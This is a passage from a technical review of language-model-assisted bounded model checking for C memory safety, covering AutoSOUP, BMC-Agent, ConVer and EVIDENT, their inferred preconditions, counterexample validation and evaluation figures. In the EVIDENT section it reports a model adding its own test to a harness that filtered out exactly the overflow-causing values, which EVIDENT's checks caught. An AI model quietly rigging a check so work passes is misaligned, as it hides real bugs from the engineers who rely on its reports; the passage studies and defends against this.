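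**i(i − 1)/2 + i = i(i + 1)/2**

which is the same formula for the next value of `i`. At the end `i` equals *n*, so the sum is *n*(*n* − 1)/2, without any unrolling.

When the language model proposes function contracts, ESBMC must also show that each function satisfies its contract and that the contracts together imply the property of the whole program. If either check fails, the model has to revise its proposal.

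With three models, ConVer verified between 82% and 96% of 45 short programs that compute, sort or search. It verified two or three of six functions from an X.509 certificate parser, which handle pointers and buffers much as network code in an embedded system does. Pirzada and colleagues attribute the lower rate to the difficulty of writing correct contracts for low-level memory operations.

For errors that need more passes through a loop than CBMC can handle, Amusuo and colleagues suggest replacing unrolling with generated invariants, or combining the two. Judging by the parser results, this will probably be hard for the kind of code AutoSOUP targets. Some loops over tables of pointers also need an invariant about every element of an array, such as that all pointers stored so far are valid, and ConVer cannot generate invariants of this kind.

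## Inferring and justifying assumptions about callers and missing functions

After AutoSOUP has set a component's scope and loop bounds, the harness still passes in almost arbitrary values, and the stubs still return almost arbitrary values. CBMC therefore reports many violations that cannot occur in the real program. Amusuo and colleagues counted an average of 580 memory-safety checks per unit proof at this stage, of which CBMC verified 413. In the finished unit proofs, it verified 532 of 539. The difference comes mainly from assumptions that a language model inferred, so the finished result is only as reliable as those assumptions.

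### From a counterexample to a precondition

AutoSOUP deals with the violations one at a time. In simplified form, the published algorithm works like this:

```
for each violated check q:
    φ = a precondition that removes the violation        (model)
    test φ in the unit proof                             (CBMC)
    for each piece of real code c that φ concerns:
        ψ = what holds when execution reaches c          (model)
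        if ψ does not imply φ:                           (model)
            φ' = φ, weakened to allow ψ                  (model)
            if q holds under φ':  φ = φ'
            else:                 report an error at q, reachable from c
    add φ to the environment model
```

At the start of the loop, the model receives the failed check, its location and the counterexample. It is prompted to trace the values back from the failed condition, through assignments and branches, to the input or stub that supplied the bad value, which is where the precondition goes.

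The best assumption is the weakest precondition, which excludes all the states that lead to the violation and no others. Finding it exactly often takes too much computation, so AutoSOUP uses an approximation that removes the violation and, ideally, excludes few safe states.

In `process_record`, suppose the stub for `get_record_count` may return any `size_t`, the buffer has 10 bytes and the loop bound is 11. CBMC reports the write to `dst[10]`. Working backwards from there takes four steps:

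1. The failed check requires `i < 10`.
2. The loop runs its body for every `i` from 0 to `n`, so the largest index it writes is `n`.
3. All the writes are valid exactly when `n` is below 10.
4. The value of `n` comes from the stub, so the assumption belongs in the stub.

**(i < 10 for every i from 0 to n) ⇔ n < 10 ⇔ n ≤ 9**

The model should therefore propose `__CPROVER_assume(n <= 9)`, which here is the weakest precondition.

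CBMC would refute the limit of 10 that Amusuo and colleagues derive in their appendix by choosing `n = 10`. After ten valid writes, `i` would be 10, the condition `10 <= 10` would hold, and the eleventh pass would write out of bounds to `dst[10]`. Because the violation would remain, AutoSOUP would reject the proposal. The loop bound cannot hide the mistake, because a bound high enough to produce the original counterexample includes the eleventh pass.

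The limit of 10 would be right for a loop that runs while `i < n`. A comment in the original listing marks the comparison in this loop as the bug, so the derivation seems to be based on the intended loop. A language model could easily make the same mistake, which would be harmless at this step.

The original example also leaves the buffer's size open, so the weakest precondition relates two unknowns, `n < dst_size`. A model working from the one real caller may instead write two constant bounds, `n <= 9` and `dst_size >= 10`. These also remove the violation, but the clean verdict then doesn't cover a caller with a 5-byte buffer and three records.

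Apart from conditions that a pointer is not null, AutoSOUP mostly produces constants. The table counts the preconditions on variables in 20 FreeRTOS unit proofs by AutoSOUP and in the engineers' proofs for the same functions.

| Kind of precondition | Engineers | AutoSOUP |
|---|---|---|
| Pointer is not null | 65 | 62 |
| Variable compared with a constant | 38 | 70 |
| Variable compared with another variable | 3 | 8 |
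| Pointer at a fixed offset from another | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 108 | 141 |

Amusuo and colleagues write that AutoSOUP adds 90% more preconditions than the engineers, but these counts give 31%.

For `prvCheckOptions`, which processes TCP options, AutoSOUP inferred that the packet's stated length never exceeds its buffer and that the packet is long enough to hold the Ethernet, IP and TCP headers, which take at least 54 bytes for IPv4 and 74 for IPv6. The engineers' proof assumes the same minimum length. This agreement is encouraging but doesn't establish that the assumption is true. An assumption of this kind, that a header is always complete, had caused the project's own unit proofs to miss a known FreeRTOS vulnerability. The assumption about `prvCheckOptions` is safe only if the code that calls the function has already dropped shorter packets.

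### Comparing the precondition with the real program

CBMC can confirm that `n <= 9` removes the violation, but it cannot tell whether the program respects that limit, because the code that would settle the question is outside the unit proof. AutoSOUP therefore has the model read the callers, or the real function behind the stub, and compare what holds there with the precondition. What happens next depends on the code that sets `count`:

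| What the real code allows | Precondition under test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `count` is at most 9 | `n <= 9` | The precondition holds and stays as an assumption |
| `count` is at most 7 | `n == 0` | The real code breaks the precondition, but every write is valid, so the model weakens it, for example to `n <= 7` |
| `count` can be 10 | `n <= 9` | The real code breaks the precondition and causes the bad write, so AutoSOUP reports an error |

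The assumption in the middle row, `n == 0`, passes all of AutoSOUP's mechanical checks, so only the comparison with the real code can show that it is too strong.

When AutoSOUP weakens a precondition for one caller, the callers it has already examined still satisfy the new one. If a caller's conditions imply φ, and φ implies the weaker φ', then the caller's conditions also imply φ'. AutoSOUP therefore needs to examine each caller only once, in any order.

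A language model, not a solver, checks whether a caller's conditions imply the precondition, and this is the weak point. If the model misses an implication that holds, the result is a false report, which an engineer can investigate. But if it accepts one that doesn't hold, the unjustified assumption stays in place and hides a real error, and CBMC's output shows no sign of the mistake.

Li and colleagues report that when GPT-5.5 made EVIDENT's final decision, it dismissed four real bugs, three of them because it reasoned incorrectly about C's integer rules. It could make similar mistakes when deciding whether a caller's checks imply a limit on `n`, since a test on a signed 64-bit value may not limit the 32-bit copy that the function receives.

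The judgement also affected AutoSOUP's results on the 60 known vulnerabilities. In one configuration, AutoSOUP inferred the relevant precondition for six of them but reported no error, because checks in the calling code or the project's default settings satisfied it. Amusuo and colleagues classed these six as unexploitable.

### A missing length check in RIOT

One of the new vulnerabilities AutoSOUP found is in RIOT's code for CoAP, a web-style protocol for small devices. The entry point, `coap_opt_put_uri_pathquery`, writes a path into a packet header. The harness gave this function a string and an output buffer, both of arbitrary size. Two calls further down, a `memcpy` copies part of the string into the buffer without comparing the sizes, and CBMC reported an invalid write there.

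The model proposed a limit on the length of the string. To test it, the model traced the string back through the callers to `nanocoap_sock_post`, a public function that takes the path as a parameter. The output buffer used in this call chain has a fixed size, and no function in the chain checks the path's length. AutoSOUP therefore reported the write as a real error. RIOT's maintainers acknowledged the report and began to investigate.

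In this case, the model had to establish that a short chain of functions lacked a check. That is easier than working out what several interacting checks guarantee, so the case is better evidence that the model can find unguarded inputs than that it can correctly approve assumptions.

### A clean verdict next to an error report

The last line of the algorithm adds the precondition to the unit proof regardless of the comparison's result. According to the appendix of *AutoSOUP*, all preconditions become assumptions, although the main text can give the impression that only those that hold do.

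Suppose `count` can reach 10. AutoSOUP reports the overflow but also leaves the assumption `n <= 9` in the stub, so running the finished unit proof gives "VERIFICATION SUCCESSFUL" for a function with a known error. If a team adds the unit proof to its automatic tests and loses the report, the tests will keep passing while the bug remains.

The clean verdict still means that CBMC found nothing else wrong, within the unit proof's limits, once the assumption excluded this error. But the two outputs have to stay together, and a comment beside each assumption that callers can break would help. After fixing the bug, an engineer should delete the assumption and run CBMC again. If the fix works, the verdict will stay clean.

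Rerunning CBMC without the assumption can also reveal violations that AutoSOUP did not record. One precondition can remove several violations with the same cause, but AutoSOUP records only the one it was working on, so the reported line may differ from the line an attacker would exploit. When Amusuo and colleagues counted the known vulnerabilities AutoSOUP had exposed, they had to remove some preconditions by hand to see whether a violation appeared at the expected line.

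### Contracts drafted from call sites

An assumption in a harness affects only that harness. A contract attaches the same condition to the function itself, as in this example from Kolyakov and colleagues, lightly tidied:

```c
unsigned inc(unsigned x)
__CPROVER_requires(x < 100)
__CPROVER_ensures(__CPROVER_return_value == x + 1)
{ return x + 1; }
```

CBMC assumes that `x` is below 100 when it checks `inc`. When it checks a caller with the contract in place of the body of `inc`, it asserts the same condition at the call, so the assumption has to be proved in the caller's unit proof.

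BMC-Agent bases its whole analysis on contracts of this kind. A model drafts each contract from the function's body and a limited number of its call sites, giving priority to conditions that the calls support. The body shows what the function's operations need, and the calls show what callers pass, what they check first and how they use the result. Sun and colleagues include the calls because a contract based on the body alone can treat a bug as intended behaviour. If the body and the calls point to different conditions, BMC-Agent records the disagreement, and the model can look up more calls before revising the contract.

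The function `read_u32` shows how a contract develops. Sun and colleagues adapted the function from VibeOS, an operating system written largely by AI, and built a small packet parser around it.

The model first proposes the precondition `p != NULL` for `read_u32`. CBMC then finds a counterexample in which `p` points to fewer than four readable bytes, so the read of `p[3]` is out of bounds. The counterexample is correct for the function alone, but no caller in the project can produce it. The model therefore strengthens the precondition to `valid_range(p, 0, 4)`, which requires four readable bytes. CBMC verifies `read_u32` under this precondition, which every caller must then be shown to satisfy.

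In the packet parser, the function that reads the items does roughly this:

```c
uint32_t items = read_u32(buf + 4);
uint64_t needed = 8 + 4 * (uint64_t)items;
if (len < needed)
    return 0;
for (uint32_t k = 0; k < items; k++)
    sum += read_u32(buf + 8 + 4 * (uint64_t)k);
```

The last call needs bytes 8 + 4(`items` − 1) through 8 + 4`items` − 1. The test guarantees that 8 + 4`items` is at most `len`, so every call meets the contract if `buf` has `len` readable bytes.

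Without the casts to 64 bits, a value of 2³⁰ in `items` would make `4 * items` wrap around to 0, and an 8-byte packet would pass the test. The first call in the loop would then read bytes 8 to 11 of an 8-byte buffer. A person or a model could easily miss the overflow, but a solver that checks the contract at the call would find it in the first pass.

### When a stronger contract is admissible

Strengthening a contract until a counterexample disappears proves nothing, since a stronger assumption can only remove violations. Sun and colleagues therefore treat a change as admissible only if it meets four conditions. Each change adds one clause, either to the precondition of the function being checked or to the postcondition of a function that a stub replaces.

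| Condition | What it requires of the new clause | What BMC-Agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | It excludes the spurious counterexample | Ensures this by construction |
| Satisfiable | It leaves at least one possible state | Can place `assert(0)` after the assumptions and confirm that CBMC reaches it |
| Non-deleting | It excludes no other counterexample, unless validation has classed that one as spurious too | Leaves this open |
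| Justified | It excludes no state that an observed caller produces and no result that the real callee produces | Has a solver check the clause at the observed calls, or at the callee's return |

The clause `valid_range(p, 0, 4)` is justified because every observed call to `read_u32` supplies four bytes. The clause `valid_range(p, 0, 8)` would also exclude the counterexample and leave some states to check, but the last item in a packet may have only four bytes left. The solver would find the call that reads that item and reject the clause.

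The purpose of the definition is to support a lemma. Call a counterexample realizable if an observed caller can supply its starting state and the real callees can return the values that appear in it. Then:

**An admissible change keeps every realizable counterexample, and removes any other only if validation has classed it as spurious.**

When the new clause is a precondition, the proof starts from a realizable counterexample, which is one whose starting state some observed caller produces. Because the clause is justified, every state that an observed caller produces satisfies it, including this one. The starting state already satisfied the old contract, so it also satisfies the new one. The rest of CBMC's query is unchanged, so the same execution is still possible and still violates the same check.

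The same argument applies to a clause about a callee's result. Because the call meets the callee's precondition and the clause is justified, every result the real callee can return satisfies the clause. The second half of the lemma restates the non-deleting condition.

BMC-Agent cannot enforce that condition, because the condition also covers counterexamples that CBMC never printed. The first half of the lemma still holds without it, because the proof of that half uses only justification, so the solver check at the calls is the most important test in the design. BMC-Agent uses this check to decide a question that AutoSOUP leaves to a language model. For callees, the check is close to the test that Shanmuganathan and colleagues apply to every restriction on a stub.

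While analysing 600 functions of VibeOS, BMC-Agent made 611 attempts to refine a contract, and the test rejected 95 of the proposed changes. After a rejection, the model receives the reason and may try again, up to a fixed limit. If it still has no acceptable clause, BMC-Agent records the counterexample as unresolved. Sun and colleagues don't break down the rejections by condition, so it is unclear how many of the rejected clauses would have hidden a state that real callers produce.

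The lemma is correct, but it assumes that a clause is justified, which the solver can check only within its own bounds. If the loop in the packet parser has a bound of 2, the solver checks only the first two calls in it. Those calls are representative here, but in another loop the fiftieth call might break the contract.

The lemma also doesn't cover a function's initial contract. If the model's first draft assumes too much, it excludes some executions from the query from the start, so the lemma has no counterexamples from them to preserve. BMC-Agent checks each function under its drafted contract, but the four conditions apply only to later changes. CBMC can still expose a bad first draft when it checks a caller, provided that it uses the contract there and asserts the precondition.

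### A public function with unknown callers

In the packet example, the reasoning about `read_u32` depends on `buf` having `len` readable bytes. The parser's inner function relies on its caller, `parse_packet`, to ensure this, and `parse_packet` relies on its own callers. Both `parse_packet` and `read_u32` are public, so code outside the project can call them.

Suppose an outside program passes `read_u32` a 2-byte buffer, so the function reads past the end. BMC-Agent has accepted the clause `valid_range(p, 0, 4)` as justified because all the observed callers satisfy it. The counterexample with the short buffer is not realizable, because no observed caller supplies that buffer. Every step is correct and the lemma holds, but the results omit the error.

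If a library function has no callers in the project, every clause passes the test, even one that allows only a single input, because there is no observed caller to break it. No counterexample that starts from a particular input is realizable, so the first half of the lemma is vacuously true. The non-deleting condition would still rule out a clause that allows only one input, but BMC-Agent leaves that condition open.

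AutoSOUP has the same gap for a function without known callers. When it finds a route to a public function, as in RIOT, the model may treat the function's parameter as unrestricted and report an error. Under BMC-Agent's definition, a length limit on that parameter would be acceptable if every call in the project happened to use short paths. The two systems can therefore reach different results on the same code even if each applies its own criteria correctly.

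Sun and colleagues write that whether a short buffer counts as a security defect depends on the intended contract of the public function, and that a verifier should state which threat model it applies. They distinguish errors that existing callers can trigger from latent ones that need a new caller. This distinction seems right, but the source code often doesn't reveal the intended contract. For public functions, it is safer to ask the maintainers about every inferred precondition. They can then document it as a duty of the caller or add a check to the function.

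### Leaving every number unrestricted

EVIDENT, the system that Li and colleagues built to filter warnings about kernel drivers, avoids most of these decisions by not letting the model restrict numbers in the first place. In the sound driver with the faulty test against 16, a model might reasonably write this line in its harness:

```c
ucontrol->value[0] = Frama_C_interval(0, 16);
```

The range suits normal use of the driver, but an attacker controls the value, and the range excludes the negative numbers that cause the overflow. An earlier model-based filter and a human reviewer had both missed this bug, probably because the test is right next to the suspect loop and looks sufficient.

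EVIDENT requires the model to write `x = abstract_value(x)` instead. The model chooses which variable receives an input, and the variable's C type determines the range. The value in the sound driver is a signed 64-bit number, so it can range from −2⁶³ to 2⁶³ − 1. The model may still choose pointers, objects and callbacks, because the driver can't run without a plausible structure around it. The model must not clear a whole structure with `memset`, since that would silently set every number inside it to zero.

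The model could follow this rule and then undo its effect. In one harness it gave an index its full range and added a test of its own before calling the driver:

```c
if (ucontrol.id.index >= MAX_CHANNELS)
    return 0;
```

This removes exactly the values that might cause an overflow. EVIDENT catches it by comparing each input's possible values just after initialisation with those just before the call to the driver, and it rejects the harness if any value has disappeared. Tests inside the driver don't cause a rejection, because they run later and belong to the real program.

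Two further checks deal with harnesses that stop the analyser from reaching the suspect code. One confirms that the analysis reaches the operation in the warning. In a harness that failed this check, the model had built a structure with the wrong layout, so the driver's first access to it was invalid and the analysis stopped there. As with a vacuous success in CBMC, the lack of an alarm did not show that the later code was safe.

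The other check uses the path that the original warning gives for the suspect value. EVIDENT rejects a harness if an intermediate step on that path is unreachable while a later one is reachable. In one harness, the model had left a callback empty, so the driver took a fallback route that skipped a step on the path but still reached the suspect operation.

These checks have gaps. The range check looks at each variable separately, so it could miss a line such as `if (a != b) return 0;` in the harness, which leaves both variables with their full ranges but removes every execution in which they differ. The path check confirms that the analysis can reach each step, but not that a single execution goes through them all. Li and colleagues also assume that the model is trying to do the task and do not defend against deliberate evasion.

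They ran EVIDENT with four models on the same 200 warnings, which include 160 false alarms and 40 real bugs.

| Model | False alarms dismissed | Real bugs dismissed | Warnings without a usable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 102 | 0 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98 | 0 | 14 |
| GLM-5.1 | 94 | 0 | 23 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 78 | 0 | 47 |

The weaker models mainly made EVIDENT less useful rather than less safe, because they more often failed to produce an acceptable harness, and EVIDENT keeps the warning when that happens. Six of the warnings without a result concerned real bugs, and in all six the harness had failed one of the checks.

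BugLens, an earlier system in which the model gives the verdict, dismissed between 4 and 17 of the real bugs with the same four models. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5 with access to the kernel source, dismissed 18, and still dismissed 11 when given extra instructions to avoid missing bugs. Those instructions helped much less than taking the decision away from the model, as EVIDENT does. However, EVIDENT leaves more warnings to inspect. With GPT-5.5, it dismissed 102 false alarms, while BugLens dismissed 127.

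The zeros should be read with some caution. Li and colleagues developed their checks on harnesses for these same 200 warnings, although a different model had written those harnesses. All but one of the 40 bugs came from the same detector. A system that misses 7% of bugs would also have about a one-in-twenty chance of missing none in a fresh sample of 40.

Making no assumptions about numbers also leaves false alarms that a justified assumption would remove. Of the 58 false alarms that remained with GPT-5.5, nine involved a limit that a caller enforces but the harness had skipped. AutoSOUP would try to write such a limit as a precondition and have a model compare it with the callers. EVIDENT can instead start its harness further up the call path, so that the caller's test runs as part of the analysis. The limit then needs no justification, but the model has to construct more kernel state before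 the driver can run.

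## Telling real counterexamples from spurious ones

Before a system adds an assumption to remove a counterexample, it has to decide that the counterexample is spurious. This decision comes up often. When AutoSOUP began adding assumptions, its unit proofs averaged 167 failing checks each.

A single unrestricted value can cause many of these failures. Amusuo and colleagues list six separate checks that CBMC can apply to a pointer at each dereference. A stub that returns an arbitrary pointer can cause several of them to fail on every line that uses the result. CBMC may also report another spurious counterexample after the first is removed. The stub for `toAdd` produced three before CBMC found the real error.

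Wrongly dismissing a counterexample can hide a real bug, just as a bad assumption can. Suppose `count` can reach 10 in the real program and CBMC reports the write to `dst[10]`. If a model labels the report unrealistic and drops it, the overflow stays in the program, as it would if the stub assumed `n <= 9` without justification. The dismissal is harder to notice, because it appears only in the logs, while the assumption would appear in the unit proof. In BMC-Agent, a dismissal can also become an assumption, because the system tries to strengthen a contract to exclude the counterexample it has rejected.

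### BMC-Agent's four stages

BMC-Agent first merges related counterexamples and keeps a few representatives for each class of property. It then puts these through four stages.

| Stage | What BMC-Agent does | What decides | What a pass shows | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Callees | Reruns the checker with the callees' real bodies | Solver | The violation does not depend on a stub | Whether any caller supplies the inputs |
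| Callers | Checks, one caller at a time, whether the inputs can arise | Solver | Each call in a chain is feasible by itself | Whether one execution can make all the calls |
| Replay | Compiles and runs a program that starts at the top of the chain | Execution | The fault occurs in a complete run on the host machine | Whether the real system allows that starting sequence |
| Realism audit | Has a model read the contract, harness, program state and source code | Model | The model finds the state plausible | Whether the model is right |

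The first stage would remove the false report in the earlier `read_header` example. The stub could return any slot, but the real function returns only 0 to 3, so with the real body in place CBMC could no longer produce a bad index into `table`. The loop bounds still apply in the rerun, however, so a real counterexample can disappear if the callee needs more loop iterations than its bound allows.

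In the second stage, BMC-Agent works up the call graph one call at a time. A chain can pass every one of these checks and still be impossible as a whole, as in this example:

```c
static void put(char *buf, size_t n) {
    buf[n] = 0;                     /* buf has 10 bytes */
}

static void relay(char *buf, size_t n, bool checked) {
    if (checked)
        put(buf, n);
}

void top(char *buf, size_t n) {
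    relay(buf, n, n < 10);
}
```

CBMC reports an invalid write in `put` for `n = 10`. `relay` can pass 10 to `put` only when `checked` is true, but `top` can pass 10 to `relay` only when `checked` is false. No run of `top` therefore writes to `buf[10]`, even though each call can pass a 10 when considered separately. A solver would detect the conflict if the query about `top` also required `checked` to be true. When a query leaves out any part of the state, every call in a chain can be feasible separately even if the whole chain is not.

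### What a replay can settle

Replay closes this gap by running the whole chain at once. A model writes a program that calls the function at the top and drives execution down to the fault. BMC-Agent then compiles and runs the program, and BMC-Agent, not the model, decides the outcome. It counts a fault only if it occurs during or after the call to the target function, so it ignores crashes that happen while the program is still setting up its data.

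A crash still shows only what happens from the state the program set up. In an earlier run on VibeOS, BMC-Agent replayed `net_get_mac`, which copies a six-byte network address into the caller's buffer. The function had no callers in the kernel, so BMC-Agent treated it as an entry point and passed it a null pointer. The program crashed, as it would for almost any function that writes through a pointer without checking it for null. Whether this is a bug depends on what the function's callers are supposed to guarantee.

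The replay program can also cause the crash itself. Sun and colleagues describe a counterexample in which VibeOS's memory allocator `calloc` is called with 2⁶³ elements of size 0. They write that the product wraps around to 0, but 2⁶³ × 0 is 0 without overflow. The replay crashed because the program then used the empty block as an array of 2⁶³ elements. `calloc` does have an overflow bug, which 2⁶³ elements of size 2 would trigger, but this replay was not evidence of it. The crash came after the call, so the rule about where a fault must occur would not clearly exclude it.

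A replay that doesn't crash is weak evidence that a bug is absent. VibeOS runs on 64-bit ARM processors, while the replays in that earlier evaluation ran on an x86-64 Linux machine. That machine lacks the device's hardware registers and memory layout, and the replay program controls only part of the system's state. The processors also handle some errors differently. For example, integer division by zero stops a program on x86, but on 64-bit ARM it returns zero and the program continues.

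Some counterexamples cannot be replayed. BMC-Agent could not compile a separate program for `vfs_lookup`, which resolves file paths, because the function reads global state. The function splits a path into parts and stores them in a 32-entry array without checking how many there are. A path with 33 parts can overflow the array while staying within the 256-character path limit. BMC-Agent kept this finding but did not mark it as confirmed by execution.

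Many invalid accesses cause no visible failure. The BMC-Agent developers describe on their project website, AProver, how they run replays under a sanitizer, which is compiler instrumentation that stops a program at many invalid accesses. This should reduce the number of silent errors, but it can't supply hardware that the replay lacks.

Shanmuganathan and colleagues rely on replay more heavily, since their system treats a counterexample as spurious whenever the replay runs without failing. This is easier to defend for developers' assertions, because a failed assertion is visible on any machine. A wrong verdict also does limited harm, because CBMC checks the resulting restriction on the stub against the real function. They say this method prevented 11 false reports in their curl and libuv case studies.

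### The model's judgement of realism

Some counterexamples survive the first three stages but depend on a state that the deployed system never enters. Sun and colleagues give uninitialised global variables and impossible hardware states as examples. A language model therefore reads the evidence and labels each remaining counterexample realistic or unrealistic. No solver checks the label, so this stage can dismiss a real bug or accept a spurious one.

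The model accepted a spurious counterexample in the XML library libxml2. BMC-Agent reported a fault in `xmlBufGrowInternal`, the replay crashed, and the model rated the finding realistic. The crash required a buffer structure whose `content` pointer was null while its `contentIO` pointer was not. Human reviewers saw that libxml2 clears `contentIO` everywhere it clears `content`, so a caller could produce that state only by writing directly to the structure's fields, which the library's interface doesn't allow.

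BMC-Agent's developers turned mistakes of this kind into permanent rules, and the tool now dismisses recurring cases by matching them against known patterns, without calling the model. This saves money and makes the results more consistent. But a rule that is too broad would dismiss real errors every time they match it. For example, a null global variable is usually a spurious starting state if the library initialises it, but a program that skips the initialisation could reach that state.

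### From 3,670 counterexamples to 21 bugs

The numbers for the 600 VibeOS functions show how much of the work comes after CBMC has finished.

| Point in the process | Number remaining |
|---|---|
| Counterexamples before merging | 3,670 |
| Groups after merging | 785 |
| Pairs of a function and a violated property sent to the realism audit | 161 |
| Candidates in the final report | 43 |
| Bugs confirmed by people who read the source code | 21 |

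Most of the first drop comes from merging repeated counterexamples, not from rejecting false alarms. Merging is risky because counterexamples that look alike can have different causes. If a group's representatives are spurious, a real counterexample in that group may never reach validation. The next drop is hard to interpret because the unit changes. Several groups can concern the same function and property, so BMC-Agent did not necessarily reject all 624 groups that seem to disappear.

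People confirmed 21 of the 43 final candidates as bugs. Sun and colleagues counted a finding only if the source contained a concrete bug at a reachable boundary of VibeOS, so some of the other 22 may be weaknesses that need a further assumption to become harmful. The result still does not fit the promise on the AProver website that "no false alarm ships". Each confirmed bug is a violated property, and several can come from the same programming mistake. The 21 bugs occur in 13 functions, and the website groups them into 12 defects.

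Sun and colleagues don't report how many of the counterexamples that BMC-Agent dismissed were real bugs, so the figures don't show how many errors the four stages wrongly dismissed. Some indirect evidence suggests that BMC-Agent missed real bugs. Earlier configurations reported numeric errors in `read32`, `mouse_set_pos` and `calloc`. In the later evaluation, another system, FM-Agent, reported numeric errors in all three functions and reviewers confirmed them, but none is among BMC-Agent's 21 bugs. A validation stage may have dismissed them, or the configuration agent may have left the relevant check off.

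The solver check on contracts offers some protection against BMC-Agent wrongly dismissing a real counterexample. If an observed caller can produce the counterexample, a clause that excludes that caller's state should fail the check. The check rejected 95 proposed tightenings in 611 refinement iterations. It gives no such protection when only a caller outside the project can trigger the error.

The same uncertainty affects results with no bugs. For `encoding.c` in libxml2, CBMC produced 127 counterexamples and BMC-Agent ended with no confirmed bug. Findings in 22 functions reached the realism audit, where the model rated 15 unrealistic, six uncertain and one realistic. A later check found that the one rated realistic came from the way CBMC had unrolled a loop. AProver lists this outcome alongside the project's clean verdicts, but the evidence is different because CBMC did find violations,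 and the conclusion that the file is clean depends on every dismissal being correct.

### Why removing a filter lost real bugs

In a test on 47 functions from four VibeOS modules, Sun and colleagues found that removing either replay or the realism audit left fewer candidates, with fewer false alarms among them. Both steps look like filters, so removing one should have increased both numbers.

| Configuration | Candidates | Confirmed findings |
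|---|---|---|
| All four stages | 26 | 11 |
| Without replay | 18 | 7 |
| Without the realism audit | 11 | 1 |

The audit's effect is easier to explain because its judgements also guide contract repair. CBMC may print a spurious counterexample for a check that a real execution can also violate. Once BMC-Agent recognises that counterexample as spurious and repairs the contract to exclude it, a new run can find the real one. Without the audit, BMC-Agent loses much of the information it needs for that repair. Replay probably matters because a captured crash supports findings that BMC-Agent would otherwise drop, though Sun and colleagues don't trace the four lost findings individually.

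The `calloc` example shows how the repair works and how it can hide a correct warning. That earlier configuration ran CBMC with unwinding assertions, and the first failure was that a loop could run past its bound of 4. BMC-Agent classed this as spurious and tightened the precondition to exclude the inputs that caused it, and the next run produced the counterexample with 2⁶³ elements. But a failed unwinding assertion is a correct warning that the check is incomplete. Excluding those inputs removed the warning without checking the longer loops.

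The ablation supports the claim that the stages depend on each other, but it can't show how complete any configuration is. The reference set is the 11 findings that the full system produced and people confirmed, so the full system scores 11 out of 11 by construction, and a reduced version gets no credit for a real bug that the full system missed. The sample is also small, and the paper gives one result per configuration, so some of the difference between 11 and 7 could come from variation between runs of the same model.

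### AutoSOUP's reports of new vulnerabilities

AutoSOUP has no replay stage. It uses a language model to decide whether a caller can violate an inferred precondition, and reports an error if so. BMC-Agent's second stage uses a solver to answer much the same question.

AutoSOUP reported 63 potential errors of this kind with only the entry point's file in scope, and 99 with the neighbouring files included. Amusuo and colleagues reviewed a subset of these reports and confirmed 20 new vulnerabilities that an outside attacker could trigger. Maintainers have fixed five, one of which received a public vulnerability number. They did not assign numbers to the other four because an attacker would first have to compromise the application running on the device, which their threat model excludes. The remaining 15 were still under investigation when the paper appeared.

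The 20 confirmed vulnerabilities are good evidence that AutoSOUP can find errors people had missed, but they don't yield a false-alarm rate. If the reviewers read *m* reports, and each vulnerability accounts for one of them, then:

**share of reviewed reports not confirmed = 1 − 20/m**

The paper doesn't give *m*, the number of reports reviewed. With 20 real errors, the spurious share would be 20% if 25 reports were reviewed and 80% if 100 were. Dividing 20 by 63 or 99 would count every unreviewed report as spurious. Adding the two totals could count the same errors twice, since both configurations ran on many of the same components.

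Knowing *m* would still not be enough to estimate the rate for all the reports. Amusuo and colleagues don't explain how they chose the subset, and reviewers who start with the most promising reports will confirm a larger share than they would in a random sample. One vulnerability can also produce several reports, because the same bad input may violate several checks. A report that fails their test may still describe a real memory error that no outside attacker can trigger.

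## What the evaluations measured

The 20 new vulnerabilities show that AutoSOUP can find errors, but not how many it misses. To estimate that, Amusuo and colleagues put known vulnerabilities back into real code and checked whether AutoSOUP exposed them. Sun and colleagues evaluated BMC-Agent mainly by running it and other verifiers on the same programs.

### AutoSOUP on 60 known vulnerabilities

The tests used four embedded operating systems, Zephyr, RIOT, Contiki-NG and FreeRTOS, which range from about 190,000 to 2.3 million lines. The known vulnerabilities come from only the first three, because the FreeRTOS entries in the National Vulnerability Database did not name the commits that fixed them. For each of those three, Amusuo and colleagues took the first 20 entries where the function still existed and the advisory identified both the faulty access and the fixing commit. They then undid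 each fix.

The 60 vulnerabilities affect 57 functions, which the researchers used as entry points. To see how AutoSOUP performs on code without a known error, they also picked 100 functions at random from modules that handle untrusted data, such as Bluetooth and USB. They report results for 84 of these.

The language model was OpenAI's gpt-5.3-codex. Each CBMC run could take up to 30 minutes and each unit proof up to 24 hours. AutoSOUP ran on all the functions with a narrow scope, which covered only the entry point's file, and on the 57 vulnerable functions with a wide scope, which also covered the neighbouring files.

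The two baselines were Seeker, an existing verifier, and a Codex agent that wrote whole unit proofs. Seeker is the subject of *Memory-Safety Verification of Open Programs With Angelic Assumptions* (2025) and follows an approach that Lahiri, Lal and colleagues proposed in *Angelic Verification*. Under this approach, a verifier warns about an error only when no acceptable assumption about the missing code would rule it out.

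| | AutoSOUP, narrow | AutoSOUP, wide | Codex | AutoSOUP, random functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions | 57 | 57 | 57 | 84 |
| Unit proof compiles and verifies the intended function | 53 (93%) | 51 (89.5%) | 18 (31.6%) | 77 (91.7%) |
| CBMC finishes | 55 (96.5%) | 52 (91.2%) | 40 (70.2%) | 64 (76.2%) |
| Known vulnerabilities exposed | 40 of 60 | 39 of 60 | 17 of 60 | |
| Average lines covered | 109 | 147 | 58 | 89 |

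CBMC finished on 40 of Codex's unit proofs, but only 18 verified the intended function. In at least 22 cases, a user would have received a result about some other code. The share of properties verified would not have revealed this. CBMC counts a property in unreached code as verified, so the share among valid proofs was 99% for Codex and 97% for AutoSOUP with the narrow scope.

The introduction to *AutoSOUP* reports that the tool verifies 93% of targets, which is consistent with the results for the vulnerable functions at the narrow scope. CBMC finished for only 76% of the random functions. The 76% figure is probably the better guide for a team starting on new code.

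Seeker exposed 25 of the 60 vulnerabilities. AutoSOUP with the narrow scope therefore exposed 15 more than Seeker (25 percentage points) and 23 more than Codex (38 percentage points). The paper's introduction gives these gaps as 28.5% and 38.7%, which don't match the counts. Seeker's count may be too high, because its output has too little detail to confirm the cause of a warning, so Amusuo and colleagues credited it with any violation at the known faulty line.

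None of these scores accounts for false alarms, so a tool could raise its score by reporting more errors. AutoSOUP with the narrow scope reported an average of 4.7 errors per unit proof, compared with 1.6 for Codex. Without knowing how many of those reports were spurious, one can't say how much of AutoSOUP's lead came with extra review work.

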